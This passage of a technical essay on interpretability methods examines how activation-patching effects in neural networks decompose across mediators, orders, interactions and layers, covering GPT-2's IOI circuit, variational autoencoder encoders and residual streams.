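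There are four paths from college to voting in this model but only three terms in the sum. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* explains that when one mediator affects another, part of the effect passes through both and does not belong to either one alone. Kundu, Chen and Song (2026), in *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways*, write a four-term sum for two mediators, with one term for each path. This sum requires M₁ to send one value to the output and a different one to M₂, which makes M₁ a recanting witness. Their general definition for longer sequences avoids this by giving each mediator a single value wherever it appears, as Zhou's does. In a network, the experimenter can send different values of M₁ to the output and to M₂, and so can measure all four terms.

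### How the order changes the contributions

Zhou points out that with K mediators, the parts can be switched in (K + 1)! orders, each with its own sum. Two mediators give six orders, and twelve give about 6.2 billion. The causal order of the mediators determines which values are recomputed, but not which part to switch first.

Adding a third part to the earlier example, m + b + 2mb, shows how much the order can matter. Let

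Y = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ + x₃

where each x goes from 0 to 1 and none affects the others. The total effect is 5.

| How the experimenter measures the contributions | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulatively, in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Cumulatively, in the order x₂, x₁, x₃ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Average over all six orders | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Each alone, starting from the corrupted run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
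| Each alone, starting from the clean run | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Switching on x₁, x₂ and x₃ in that order takes the output from 0 to 1, then to 4, then to 5. The product 2x₁x₂ is zero until both x₁ and x₂ are on, so the sum assigns its whole value to whichever comes second. x₃ doesn't interact with the other inputs, so it contributes 1 in every order.

The same rule holds for any network, because any function of on–off switches is a constant plus a coefficient for each switch and for each combination of switches. Ou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts*, write this out for two mediators. With r₀ as the switch for the direct route and r₁ and r₂ as those for the mediators, the average outcome is

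θ + β₀r₀ + β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + β₀₁r₀r₁ + β₀₂r₀r₂ + β₁₂r₁r₂ + β₀₁₂r₀r₁r₂

In Zhou's order the contributions are

- direct route: β₀
- M₂: β₂ + β₀₂
- M₁: β₁ + β₀₁ + β₁₂ + β₀₁₂

M₁'s contribution includes every interaction involving M₁ because M₁ comes last in the order, while the direct route's contribution includes no interactions because it comes first. A large contribution from M₁ could therefore mean that M₁ has a strong effect on its own, or only that the effects of other parts depend on it.

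### Measuring everything from one baseline

The experimenter can avoid choosing an order by starting every measurement from the same run. If that is the corrupted run, the contributions in the formula above are β₀, β₁ and β₂. They leave a remainder of β₀₁ + β₀₂ + β₁₂ + β₀₁₂, which is the sum of all the interactions. In the numerical example, these contributions add up to 3 and the remainder is 2. If every measurement starts from the clean run instead, the contributions add up to 7, because the interaction between x₁ and x₂ is counted in full for both. An experimenter would get 3 by denoising the parts one at a time and 7 by noising them one at a time.

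Ou and colleagues applied both approaches to data on about 20,000 American adults in each of 2009 and 2016. They examined gaps in healthcare spending between racial and ethnic groups, with socioeconomic status, insurance, health behaviours and health status as ordered mediators. They calculated how a gap would change if two groups had the same distribution of a mediator, rather than treating race as something an experimenter could change.

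The one-baseline and cumulative results were broadly similar, but they differed for health behaviours (smoking and exercise). The contribution of health behaviours was almost never statistically significant when measured from one baseline, but it was significant in most comparisons between groups in the cumulative sum. In the comparison of Asian and Hispanic adults, it also changed direction between the two methods. Ou and colleagues take these discrepancies as a sign of interactions. The change in significance alone would be weak evidence, since two similar estimates can fall on either side of the threshold.

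Interactions can easily reverse the sign of a part's contribution when the order changes. If a part lowers the output by 1 on its own but its interaction with another part adds 3, it contributes −1 when it goes first and 2 when it goes second, and both figures are correct.

Ou and colleagues used the one-baseline effects in their main analysis to estimate what a policy aimed at a single mediator might achieve. A programme that extended insurance, for example, would not also equalize incomes. They also had to assume a causal order for the mediators, which they could not confirm from their data. The main contributors were much the same under an alternative order. A neural network's architecture determines which components can affect which others, so the experimenter doesn't need this assumption.

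### Averaging over the orders

The average over all orders is called the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. The Shapley values still sum exactly to TE, because the contributions sum to TE in every order.

Let N be the set of all n parts and F(S) the output when the parts in S are on. The average contribution of part i is

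φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of other parts. The first factor is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S go on before i.

The formula divides each interaction equally among the parts involved. In any one order, the interaction goes to whichever of these parts switches last, and across all orders each part is last equally often. Each part therefore receives half of a two-way interaction or a third of a three-way one. In the numerical example, x₁ and x₂ each receive half of the interaction of 2, which brings both to 2. With a single mediator, the average is PIE + INT/2, halfway between the denoising and noising effects.

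Equal division treats the parts symmetrically, but it discards information. In an AND circuit, unit A contributes 0 if it is turned on before unit B and 1 if it is turned on after. In an OR circuit, it contributes 1 if it is turned on first and 0 if second. Averaging over the two orders gives ½ in both circuits, so an experimenter who saw only the averages couldn't tell whether the output requires both units or just one.

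### Keeping the interactions separate

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a formula that gives every interaction its own term instead of assigning it to a component. Let Y(C) be the output of a clean run in which the experimenter patches every component in the set C to its corrupted value, and let Y(∅) be the output of the clean run without patches. Then

Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ TIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

where M runs over the components in C, and T runs over every group of two or more of them. The cross-interaction of a group is

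xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R)

summed over every subset R of T, including the empty set and T itself. For two components this becomes

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

which is the effect of patching both minus the effects of patching each alone. For three components, the term is whatever remains of the joint effect after subtracting the three single effects and the three pair terms.

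The proof works by cancellation, like that of the telescoping sum. If T is allowed to be a single component, xINT(T) is that component's TIE, so the right-hand side of the theorem is a sum over all non-empty groups T. If a set R is neither empty nor the whole of C and leaves out k components, Y(R) appears once for every group that contains R, with signs that alternate with the size of the group. These signs add up to the binomial expansion of (1 − 1)ᵏ, which is zero, so only Y(∅) and Y(C) remain. This principle is called inclusion–exclusion.

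In the numerical example, noising x₁, x₂ and x₃ separately gives effects of 3, 3 and 1. The cross-interaction of x₁ and x₂ is −2 and the others are zero, so the sum is 3 + 3 + 1 − 2 = 5. The cross-interaction is negative even though the product 2x₁x₂ has a positive coefficient, because switching off either factor removes the whole product. The separate effects therefore include this loss twice, and the cross-interaction subtracts it once.

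A negative cross-interaction means that each component's noising effect is smaller when the other is already corrupted. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that supplies it with information about repeated names, with values from −0.004 to −0.503. These heads form a chain, so corrupting one does less damage when another is already corrupted.

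Positive cross-interactions are harder to interpret because they can have different causes. Head L10H2 has an effect of only 0.05 in the intact model but 0.31 once the name movers are corrupted, which suggests that it acts as a backup for them. The negative name mover L10H7 also has a positive cross-interaction with the S-inhibition head L8H6, because corrupting L8H6 weakens L10H7's negative effect from −1.25 to −0.62. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter needs the separate effects as well as the cross-interaction.

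### Patching all 144 heads

The formula also works when each component is a group of heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues divided GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads into the 26 in the IOI circuit and the 118 outside it. They used the same 1,000 prompt pairs as in their single-head tests and patched each head at every token position.

Patching the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 4.75, while patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting all the heads did less damage than corrupting only the circuit heads in 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result was not an artefact of averaging. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that Shi and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern when removing connections instead of heads.

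Patching only the 118 other heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so those heads help the model when the circuit is intact. But when the circuit was corrupted, patching them raised the difference by 1.08, which means they were pushing the model toward the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

These measurements are enough to compare all the ways of dividing the effect. Rounding can make the sums in the table differ slightly from 3.68.

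| Division of the 3.68 | 26 circuit heads | 118 other heads | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the circuit heads first | 4.75 | −1.08 | none listed |
| Patch the other heads first | 2.24 | 1.44 | none listed |
| Average of the two orders | 3.50 | 0.18 | none listed |
| Keep the interaction separate | 4.75 | 1.44 | −2.52 |

I think the average is the most misleading row. The other heads have a sizeable effect in both orders, but in opposite directions, so the average contribution of 0.18 makes them look unimportant. Either single order also hides the reversal, but it is at least the result of an actual experiment. Only the last row contains enough information to reconstruct the others.

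The 3.68 is not the total effect of changing the prompt, because the clean prompt's tokens are still the input and the MLPs can use them. Dividing the total effect fully would require another term for this direct route.

Researchers often check a proposed circuit by patching everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. In this test, the circuit alone falls short of the full model by 1.44. According to the theorem, that shortfall is the sum of the separate noising effects of the 118 heads outside the circuit and all the interactions among them. Many heads that each seem negligible can therefore have a considerable effect together, or large separate effects can cancel.

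### Costs and uses

The table counts each combination of switches as one run and includes the two ordinary runs. Combinations that need specially computed mediator values can take extra passes.

| Method | Runs for n parts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One cumulative order | n + 1 | How much does each part add to the parts already changed? |
| One baseline | n + 2 | What would changing this part alone do? |
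| Average over all orders | 2ⁿ | What is each part's share if the parts split interactions equally? |
| Separate interactions | 2ⁿ | Which parts depend on, replace or oppose one another? |

With twelve mediators and a direct route, n is 13. One cumulative order takes 14 runs and a single baseline takes 15. The average and the full set of interactions each take 8,192 runs, which is feasible for a small network. With 144 heads and a direct route, these last two would each take about 4 × 10⁴³ runs per pair of prompts.

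The experimenter can approximate the average by drawing orders at random and averaging the contributions over them. Each order needs n − 1 intermediate runs, so 100 random orders for the 144 heads and the direct route would take 14,402 runs. The averaged contributions still sum exactly to the total effect, because the contributions do so in every order drawn, but each average has sampling error.

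The experimenter could measure interactions only between pairs of heads. There are 10,296 pairs among 144 heads, and patching each pair once is practical in a small model. The sum would then differ from the total effect by the combined value of all interactions among three or more heads. A large difference would show that larger groups matter, but not which ones.

Grouping the components reduces the number of runs much further. The IOI circuit has seven types of head. If all the remaining heads formed an eighth group, the experimenter could measure every interaction between groups in 256 runs. Interactions inside a group would be counted as part of that group's own effect. The experimenter must also know in advance which heads belong together. Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest automating the search for components with similar functions, since they expect exact control of all interactions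 to be infeasible for current models.

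## Compound and differenced effects in a sequential encoder

Treating each layer as one group reduces the fully connected encoder to three parts, which an experimenter can test with three patches. Roy and colleagues (2026) did this and used the results to divide the total effect among the layers. They found that patching any of the three layers had almost the same effect, but the encoder's architecture guarantees this result whatever the network has learned.

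### The experiments

The compound effect of layer l is the length of the shift in the latent mean after the experimenter patches the whole layer:

compound(l) = ‖μ_patched at l − μ_target‖

Roy and colleagues then subtract the next layer's compound effect:

direct(l) = compound(l) − compound(l + 1)

They call the result the layer's direct contribution, but it is not the direct effect of mediation analysis, so "differenced contribution" is a less confusing name. They number the layers from 0, so layers 0, 1 and 2 are h₁, h₂ and h₃. No hidden layer follows h₃, so they set compound(3) to zero, and the three contributions add up to compound(0).

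They describe this as path-specific activation patching, but with each layer as a single node, the encoder has only one path.

Roy and colleagues trained five types of variational autoencoder with the same fully connected structure. The types differ in what the training objective penalises:

- The standard type penalises latent distributions that depart from a standard Gaussian.
- β-VAE multiplies this penalty by four.
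- β-TC-VAE and FactorVAE also penalise statistical dependence between the latent dimensions.
- DIP-VAE-II also penalises covariance between them.

Four of the datasets were tables of census records, credit defaults, a bank's marketing calls and wine chemistry, with 11 to about 100 input features. The fifth was dSprites, which consists of 64-by-64 synthetic images of a simple shape that varies in size, rotation and position. The dSprites models had wider hidden layers, with 512, 256 and 128 units. Training every type on every dataset with three random seeds gave 75 models.

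On all five datasets, the compound effect was nearly the same at every layer. But it differed between types of autoencoder, and was consistently lowest for β-VAE and highest for DIP-VAE-II and the standard type.

In a second experiment, Roy and colleagues divided the input features into groups, such as education and employment in the census data. They perturbed one group at a time and held one layer at the activations it had before the perturbation. For group g and layer l, they computed a mediation ratio:

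MR(g, l) = [TE(g) − RE(g, l)] / TE(g)

TE is the length of the shift in μ when every layer responds to the perturbation, and RE is the length that remains when layer l cannot respond. Their ratio was close to 1 for every feature group, layer, dataset and type of autoencoder.

### Why every layer has the same effect

Let f_l be the part of the encoder up to and including layer l, and g_l the part after it. Because the encoder is a chain, g_l receives nothing except the activations of layer l. For any input x and any layer l,

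μ(x) = g_l(f_l(x))

A whole-layer patch replaces f_l(target) with f_l(source). The rest of the encoder then computes

g_l(f_l(source)) = μ(source)

which is the output of the ordinary source run. The compound effect is therefore

compound(l) = ‖μ(source) − μ(target)‖

The right-hand side does not depend on l, so the compound effects are equal. The differences between successive layers are all zero except the last, which equals the full distance because Roy and colleagues subtract zero from it.

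The proof makes no assumption about the weights or the nonlinear function, so an untrained encoder with random weights would have a flat profile too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves the corresponding result for language models. It defines a cut as a set of activations that determines the output, given whatever is the same in both runs, such as the weights. The activations at every token position in one layer form a cut, for example, so patching all of them produces exactly the total effect.

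The height of the profile still varies between models, but it can be measured without patching, as the distance between the latent means of two ordinary runs. Roy and colleagues take the differences in height as support for their measure of causal effect strength, which is how much the decoder's output changes when they vary one latent dimension. This is a reasonable consistency check because the two measurements use different halves of the autoencoder.

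It is weaker evidence for their further conclusion that the differences reflect how much information passes through the latent space, because two latent means that are 0.3 apart with a standard deviation of 0.05 are much easier to distinguish than two that are 1 apart with a standard deviation of 1.

### A three-layer example

Consider an encoder that takes in one number, x, and has two units in each hidden layer:

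h₁ = (p, q) = ReLU(x, 2 − x)

h₂ = (r, s) = ReLU(p − q, p + q)

h₃ = (u, v) = ReLU(s + r, s − r)

μ = (u/2 − v/2, u/2 − v)

Let the target input be 1 and the source input be 3.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, x = 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, −1) |
| Source, x = 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 3) | (6, 0) | (3, 3) |

Patching h₁ puts (3, 0) into the target run. The second layer then computes (3, 3), the third computes (6, 0), and μ becomes (3, 3). Patching h₂ or h₃ starts the same sequence at a later point and ends at the same μ. μ shifts by (3, 4) each time, so all three compound effects are 5. The differenced contributions are 0, 0 and 5.

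Patching has the same effect at both layers because any information that h₂ discards cannot reach μ. Roy and colleagues also attribute this flatness to the sequential structure, but they say that each layer has access to the same amount of information, which isn't quite right. The inputs 0.5 and 1 give different values of h₁, (0.5, 1.5) and (1, 1), but both give h₂ = (0, 2), so the first layer distinguishes inputs that the second does not.

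### Assigning the effect by convention

In the example, h₃ gets the whole effect of 5 because its subtraction compares a patched run with an unpatched one, whereas the subtractions for h₁ and h₂ each compare two patched runs. Continuing the series consistently would mean patching μ itself, which also gives 5.

The experimenter could just as well subtract the previous layer's compound effect and use zero for the stage before h₁. The contributions would then be 5, 0 and 0. They would still telescope, but they would assign the entire effect to h₁.

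The ordered-mediator convention also gives everything to h₁. In Zhou's order, the steps are:

1. Switching the direct route changes nothing, because x reaches μ only through h₁.
2. Switching h₃ changes nothing, because h₃ depends only on h₂, which is still (0, 2).
3. Switching h₂ changes nothing, because h₂ depends only on h₁, which is still (1, 1).
4. Switching h₁ gives it the value (3, 0). The later layers recompute, and μ moves from (0, −1) to (3, 3).

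Roy and colleagues also use L in two different ways. In their proof, L is the index of the last layer, so it is 2 when the layers are 0, 1 and 2, and the boundary condition is compound(L + 1) = 0. When they average over all feature groups and layers, L is the number of layers, which is 3. Using L = 3 in the proof would add a fourth term to the sum, for μ, and attribute the entire effect to μ.

| Convention | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | μ |
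|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the next stage, with zero after h₃ | 0 | 0 | 5 | not included |
| Subtract the next stage, with zero after μ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Subtract the previous stage, with zero before h₁ | 5 | 0 | 0 | not included |
| Ordered mediators, in Zhou's order | 5 | 0 | 0 | not included |

Every row uses the same network and the same two inputs, so a claim based on the first row that the last hidden layer is the most important would reflect only the convention used in that row.

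### Skip connections and differences between lengths

Roy and colleagues say that the contributions add up exactly to compound(0) only in sequential encoders. With skip connections, they expect a gap, and they suggest using it to measure how much of the effect travels outside the sequence.

The layer contributions add up to the first compound effect even in an encoder with skip connections. Suppose the compound effects in a residual encoder are 7, 2 and 6. The contributions are then 7 − 2 = 5, 2 − 6 = −4 and 6 − 0 = 6, which add up to 7. The middle terms cancel for any three numbers, so an experimenter who took a matching sum as evidence of a sequential encoder would conclude that every residual network was sequential. Skip connections affect what each contribution means, because a patch at one layer may no longer control everything that reaches the next.

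Another difficulty is that a differenced contribution can be negative, like the −4, even though each compound effect is a length and can't be. Differencing can also hide a change completely. If patching one layer shifts μ by (5, 12) and patching the next shifts it by (12, 5), both lengths are 13 and the differenced contribution is zero, although the two patched outputs are 9.9 apart.

Subtracting the shifts as vectors avoids this problem. The differences still telescope in each coordinate, and here the result would be (−7, 7) instead of zero. Since lengths do not add as vectors do, the experimenter has to report the vectors or their components along a chosen direction.

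### A mediation ratio of 1

The proof for patching also explains the mediation ratios. If layer l stays at the activations it had before the perturbation, the rest of the encoder computes the original μ. RE is therefore zero, and

MR = (TE − 0) / TE = 1

whenever the perturbation has any effect at all. The five datasets have 19 feature groups between them. With three layers and 15 models per dataset, this gives 855 ratios, all of which follow from the architecture.

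The ratio also does not measure the size of the effect. In β-VAE models trained on the census data, varying a latent dimension hardly changed the decoder's output, with a causal effect strength of 0.0003 compared with 0.078 for standard VAEs. Each encoder layer would still have a mediation ratio of 1 for any perturbation that moved μ even slightly.

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio cannot distinguish layers in a sequential encoder, but they also treat it as evidence that their encoders behave almost linearly. They limit the ratios to between 0 and 1 and use the proportion that was outside this range beforehand as a measure of "Nonlinear Interaction Strength" (NIS). Because NIS was zero in every model, they conclude that the encoders were linear enough for the mediation analysis to be exact.

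The three-layer example shows that a ratio of 1 does not imply a linear encoder. Raising x from 1 to 3 with h₂ held at (0, 2) leaves μ unchanged, so the ratio is (5 − 0)/5 = 1. But the encoder is not linear over this range, since raising x from 1 to 2 shifts μ by (2, 3) and raising it from 2 to 3 shifts μ by only (1, 1).

NIS would also be unreliable in networks with a bypass. The table compares the earlier example, m + b + 2mb, with a linear network in which two routes oppose each other. The mediator m and the bypass b both change from 0 to 1.

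| | Y = 3b − 2m | Y = m + b + 2mb |
|---|---|---|
| TE, with both changing | 1 | 4 |
| RE, with m held at 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Mediation ratio | (1 − 3)/1 = −2 | (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 |
| Counted by NIS | yes | no |
| Interaction | 0 | 2 |

NIS flags the linear network but misses the one with an interaction. RE is a length and can't be negative, so the ratio can't exceed 1. It falls outside the range only when holding the layer fixed makes the shift longer, which makes the ratio negative.

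Another part of Roy and colleagues' framework tests linearity more directly. They perturb each feature group at three strengths, 0.5, 1 and 2, and measure how closely the latent-space response follows a straight line.

Mediation scores can also reach 1 because of how experimenters select them. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes patching experiments on language models. The score is the proportion by which a patch reduces the divergence between two continuations of the same prompt, limited to the range from 0 to 1. For each prompt, the reported value is the highest score across all layers and a set of token positions.

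These maxima averaged 1.000 for Qwen, Phi and Llama models. The maximum must be 1 if any patch in the search covers a complete cut. The paper appropriately treats the score as evidence that a strong causal route exists, rather than that all layers take part equally.

### The slight slope on dSprites

In one partial exception to the flat profiles, Roy and colleagues noticed that the compound effect on dSprites rose slightly from the first layer to the last in some types of autoencoder. They suggest that images with 4,096 pixels need more nonlinear compression in each layer than tables with at most about 100 features.

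Nonlinear compression cannot explain the slope, since the proof holds for any amount of compression. If the experimenter patches the whole layer, uses the same input pairs at every layer, and runs the encoder without randomness, the compound effects can differ only by rounding error, which is normally far too small to see on a graph. A visible slope means the experiment departed from at least one of these conditions, or the patched values did not all come from a single source input.

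For example, the experimenter may have drawn new input pairs for each layer. The latent means are farther apart in some pairs than in others, so the averages would vary between layers by chance. This would be consistent with a slight slope that appears in only some types of autoencoder.

Inserting the average activations of several source inputs could also produce an upward slope. Suppose an encoder computes h = max(0, x), then k = max(0, h − 2), and outputs μ = k. The target input is 0, and the source inputs are 0 and 4. The sources' average h is 2, so patching it in gives k = 0 and leaves μ unchanged. Their average k is 1, so patching that in raises μ by 1. The effect is therefore larger at the later layer. Roy and colleagues describe inserting source activations, so this explanation would require an averaging step that they don't report.

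Another possibility is that they patched a fixed number of units, which would cover a larger share of the narrower layers. On dSprites, 64 units would be 12.5% of the first layer, 25% of the second and 50% of the third. But the encoders for the tables narrow in the same proportions, and their profiles were flat.

The experimenter could resolve this question by repeating the experiment with the same pairs and comparing the compound effects for each pair before averaging. Any difference larger than rounding error would point to a problem in the procedure.

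### Whether convolution makes a difference

The 2026 study builds on Roy and Misra's 2025 framework for autoencoders with convolutional encoders. Roy and colleagues say the earlier work did not identify the saturation of mediation ratios. They attribute the difference to the spatial structure of convolution, which they say allows some information to flow outside the sequence.

Roy and Misra's encoder had three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 128 channels. Each filter covered a 4-by-4 window and moved two positions at a time. An activation in the third layer therefore depends on a 22-by-22-pixel region of the image, and different activations depend on different regions. Convolution alone cannot change the result if the experimenter patches every channel at every position. Each layer receives its input only from the layer before, so the equation μ(x) = g_l(f_l(x)) still holds, the profile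 is flat, and every mediation ratio is 1.

Roy and Misra studied components of a different size. They describe activation patching as a way to identify individual neurons, and they report mediation strengths for single channels. In an early version of the study, three channels in the first layer had strengths of 0.642, 0.587 and 0.613 for the shape of the object. The strength of a single channel does not have to be 1, because the effect can also pass through the other channels in the layer.

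Roy and Misra also report mediation strengths for layers, but these can't be the shares of the effect that pass through whole layers, which would all be 1. The same early version gives average strengths for shape of 0.423, 0.567 and 0.328 in the three layers of the standard autoencoder. Averaging over channels can produce small numbers. If the 128 channels of the third layer contributed equally and their effects added up to the total, each would contribute 0.8%, even though the layer carried the whole effect.

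A later version covered six autoencoder types and five image datasets in 90 training runs. For shape in β-VAE on dSprites, the strengths for the first, second and third layers were 0.139, 0.120 and 0.001. Roy and Misra conclude that the third layer mostly refines what the earlier layers have encoded. However, the signal must pass through the third layer to reach the latent mean, so 0.001 cannot be the share that the whole layer carries.

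Elsewhere in the same version, total mediation values range from about 191 to 588, so the scale is not a proportion. In the early version, β-VAE's mediation for shape was strongest in the third layer, at 0.613. Without a common scale, these figures do not establish which layer matters most or that convolutional encoders avoid the saturation.

### Patches that can distinguish layers

A patch can distinguish layers in a chain only if it leaves part of the layer unchanged. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of interpretability research, describes whole layers as a common starting point. Smaller patches can show whether a few units carry the effect or it is spread across the layer.

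The next table shows the shifts from patching one unit at a time in the three-layer example. The last column gives each shift's share of the total shift, (3, 4). For a shift d, the share is d · (3, 4)/25, the component of d along the total shift divided by the total shift's length. Unlike lengths, these shares have a sign, and they add up when there is no interaction.

| Patched unit | μ after the patch | Shift | Length | Share of total |
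|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, first unit | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 56% |
| h₁, second unit | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 44% |
| h₂, first unit | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 3.5) | 4.30 | 86% |
| h₂, second unit | (0, −1.5) | (0, −0.5) | 0.50 | −8% |
| h₃, first unit | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 56% |
| h₃, second unit | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 44% |

The first and third layers divide the effect almost equally between their units, while the second relies mostly on its first unit. In h₂, the shares add up to 78%. The other 22% is an interaction that arises because patching the first unit alone pushes the input of a later ReLU below zero.

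The differenced contributions for the first unit of each layer are 2.83 − 4.30 = −1.47, then 4.30 − 2.83 = 1.47, and finally 2.83. They still add up to the first compound effect, but that is now 2.83 and no longer equals the total effect of 5. The negative contribution means only that patching the first unit of h₂ has a larger effect than patching the first unit of h₁, not that h₁ opposes the change.

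In the last hidden layer, single-unit effects add exactly, because μ is a weighted sum of h₃ plus a constant. Patching one unit shifts μ by the change in that unit times its outgoing weights. An experimenter can therefore calculate the single-unit effects in h₃ from the two ordinary runs, without patching.

Comparing average unit effects across layers can be misleading when the layers have different widths. If the unit effects in each layer of the encoder for tables added up to the total shift, the average unit's share would be 0.4% in a layer of 256 units, 0.8% in one of 128, and 1.6% in one of 64. The average would increase with depth only because the layers get narrower. It is more useful to compare how many units the experimenter has to patch together in each layer to recover, say, 90% of the total shift.

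Random subsets of the same size provide a baseline for such a comparison. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this control on a convolutional image classifier, though it amplifies or removes filters instead of patching them. The first test amplified filters associated with a target class and checked whether the classifier switched to that class. The chosen filters had a reported advantage of 69.6 percentage points over random ones. The second test set eight filters associated with an image's own class to zero and checked whether this disrupted the correct classification, with a reported advantage of 34.7 percentage points. Without the random baseline, an experimenter could not tell whether the effect depended on which filters were changed or only on how many.

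In a transformer encoder, the experimenter can also patch only some token positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz use two movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. In the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the output about half as far as patching all the positions.

Patching part of a layer can also have a larger effect than patching the whole layer. On a similar task in Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching only the adjective and verb positions produced 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. Patching the remaining positions as well would bring the effect back to 100%.

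This can happen without any interaction if the patch replaces a direction instead of a unit. Let Δ be the difference between the source and target activations of a layer, w the gradient of one output number with respect to that layer, and d a direction of length 1. To first order, patching along d changes the output by

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

For a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the first-order effect of patching the whole layer. Some of them can be negative, and then the rest add up to more than the whole. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so patching the whole layer changes the output by 1. Patching only the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and patching only the direction perpendicular to that one changes it by −0.207.

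A large effect along a direction or in a subset of units is weak evidence that the experimenter has isolated what the network normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives an example with four units, A, B, C and D, and the output A − B + C/2 + D/2. On ordinary inputs, A and B are always equal, so they cancel. If the target values are (2, 2, 1, 1) and the source values are (5, 5, 1, 1), the output is 1 in both runs. Patching only A from the source into the target raises the output to 4, although A and B normally change together and leave the output the same.

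The three-layer example has the same weakness. Five of the six single-unit patches in the table create a layer state that no input x could produce. The exception, patching the second unit of h₂, creates the state (0, 3), which also occurs when x = −1.

Methods that learn which direction to patch can exploit such states. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that the patched network gives a desired answer. On the movie reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz applied it to Qwen2.5-0.5B's last internal state before the output. When the training objective kept rewarding a stronger answer, patching along the learned direction produced three times the total effect. Across the six smallest models they tested, the patching effect ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 times the total effect. When they instead trained the direction to match the total effect, the patching effect was close to that value in tests on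 fourteen models.

Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. In a sequential encoder, this reference value is the same at every layer, and two ordinary runs are enough to measure it.

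## Residual encoders: a block's own write and the response of later blocks

Each block in a residual encoder adds its output to a running sum, so an experimenter can patch what one block adds (its write) and leave the rest of the sum alone. The changed write reaches the end of the network directly through the skip connections. It also changes the input of every later block, and those blocks may write something different in response. Because the writes are added together, the experimenter can separate these two effects exactly, apart from a complication at the final normalization step.

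### The unrolled sum

Let h₀ be the input embedding, the vector that enters the first block, and let wₗ be the write of block l. Each attention layer and each MLP counts as one block. Then

h₁ = h₀ + w₁

h₂ = h₁ + w₂ = h₀ + w₁ + w₂

and so on up to the final state,

hₙ = h₀ + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

This is another telescoping sum, because each write is the difference between two successive states, hₗ − hₗ₋₁. If the output is a fixed matrix P times the final state, it splits in the same way:

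Y = Ph₀ + Pw₁ + Pw₂ + … + Pwₙ

Each term is one block's direct contribution. If a patch changes wₖ and all the other writes stay as they were, the output changes by P times the change in wₖ, which is the direct effect of that write. (In earlier sections, the direct effect was the part of the input's effect that went around a mediator. Here the write is the cause, and the later blocks are the mediators.)

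The experimenter needs only two ordinary runs to calculate how much each direct contribution changes when the input changes. These changes add up to the total effect, however nonlinear the blocks are, because the stream only adds writes together.

In a transformer, the sum describes one token position at a time. McGrath and colleagues point out that a component at any other position has no direct effect on that position's output, because an attention head must first move its information there.

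### An example with two blocks

Let the stream be a single number and let two blocks, f and g, each copy their input:

h₁ = x + f(x)

h₂ = h₁ + g(h₁)

When x is 0, everything is 0. When x is 1, f writes 1, h₁ is 2, g writes 2, and the output h₂ is 4. The embedding therefore contributes 1 to the output, f's write contributes 1, and g's write contributes 2.

If we keep x at 0 and patch in f's write from the other run, h₁ becomes 1, so g writes 1 and the output is 2. Half of this output comes directly from f and half from g's response. The table gives the same breakdown for each quantity the experimenter could patch.

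| Patched quantity | Direct effect | Change in f's write | Change in g's write | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, with f and g responding | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| f's write, with g responding | 1 | none | 1 | 2 |
| g's write | 2 | none | none | 2 |

The direct effects add up to 4, but the total effects add up to 8 because some paths contribute to more than one total. The path from x through f and then g contributes to all three.

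Differencing the totals, as Roy and colleagues did for the layers of their sequential encoder, gives 4 − 2 = 2, then 2 − 2 = 0, and finally 2. These numbers also add up to 4, but they are not the direct effects. For f, the subtraction is

(f's direct effect + g's response to f) − g's direct effect = (1 + 1) − 2 = 0

The subtraction would recover f's direct effect only if the whole change in g's write were a response to f. Here g also responds to x through the skip connection, so the subtraction removes too much and f appears to contribute nothing.

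The direct effects also follow a convention, which is to credit each path to the last block on it. Pinning produced the same convention for ordered mediators. Here g contributes 2, but 1 of that exists only because f changed g's input.

### Patching the whole stream

Patching the state h₁ instead of f's write sets h₁ to 2 in the run with x = 0. g then writes 2, and the output is 4, the same as in the source run. The state contains the embedding and every earlier write, so patching it removes everything that came from the target input. Patching h₀ or h₂ also gives 4.

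In a transformer, this holds only if the patch covers every token position, in which case the profile is as flat as in a chain. The exception is an image encoder that takes its output from one special token, because after the last attention layer that token's state alone determines the output.

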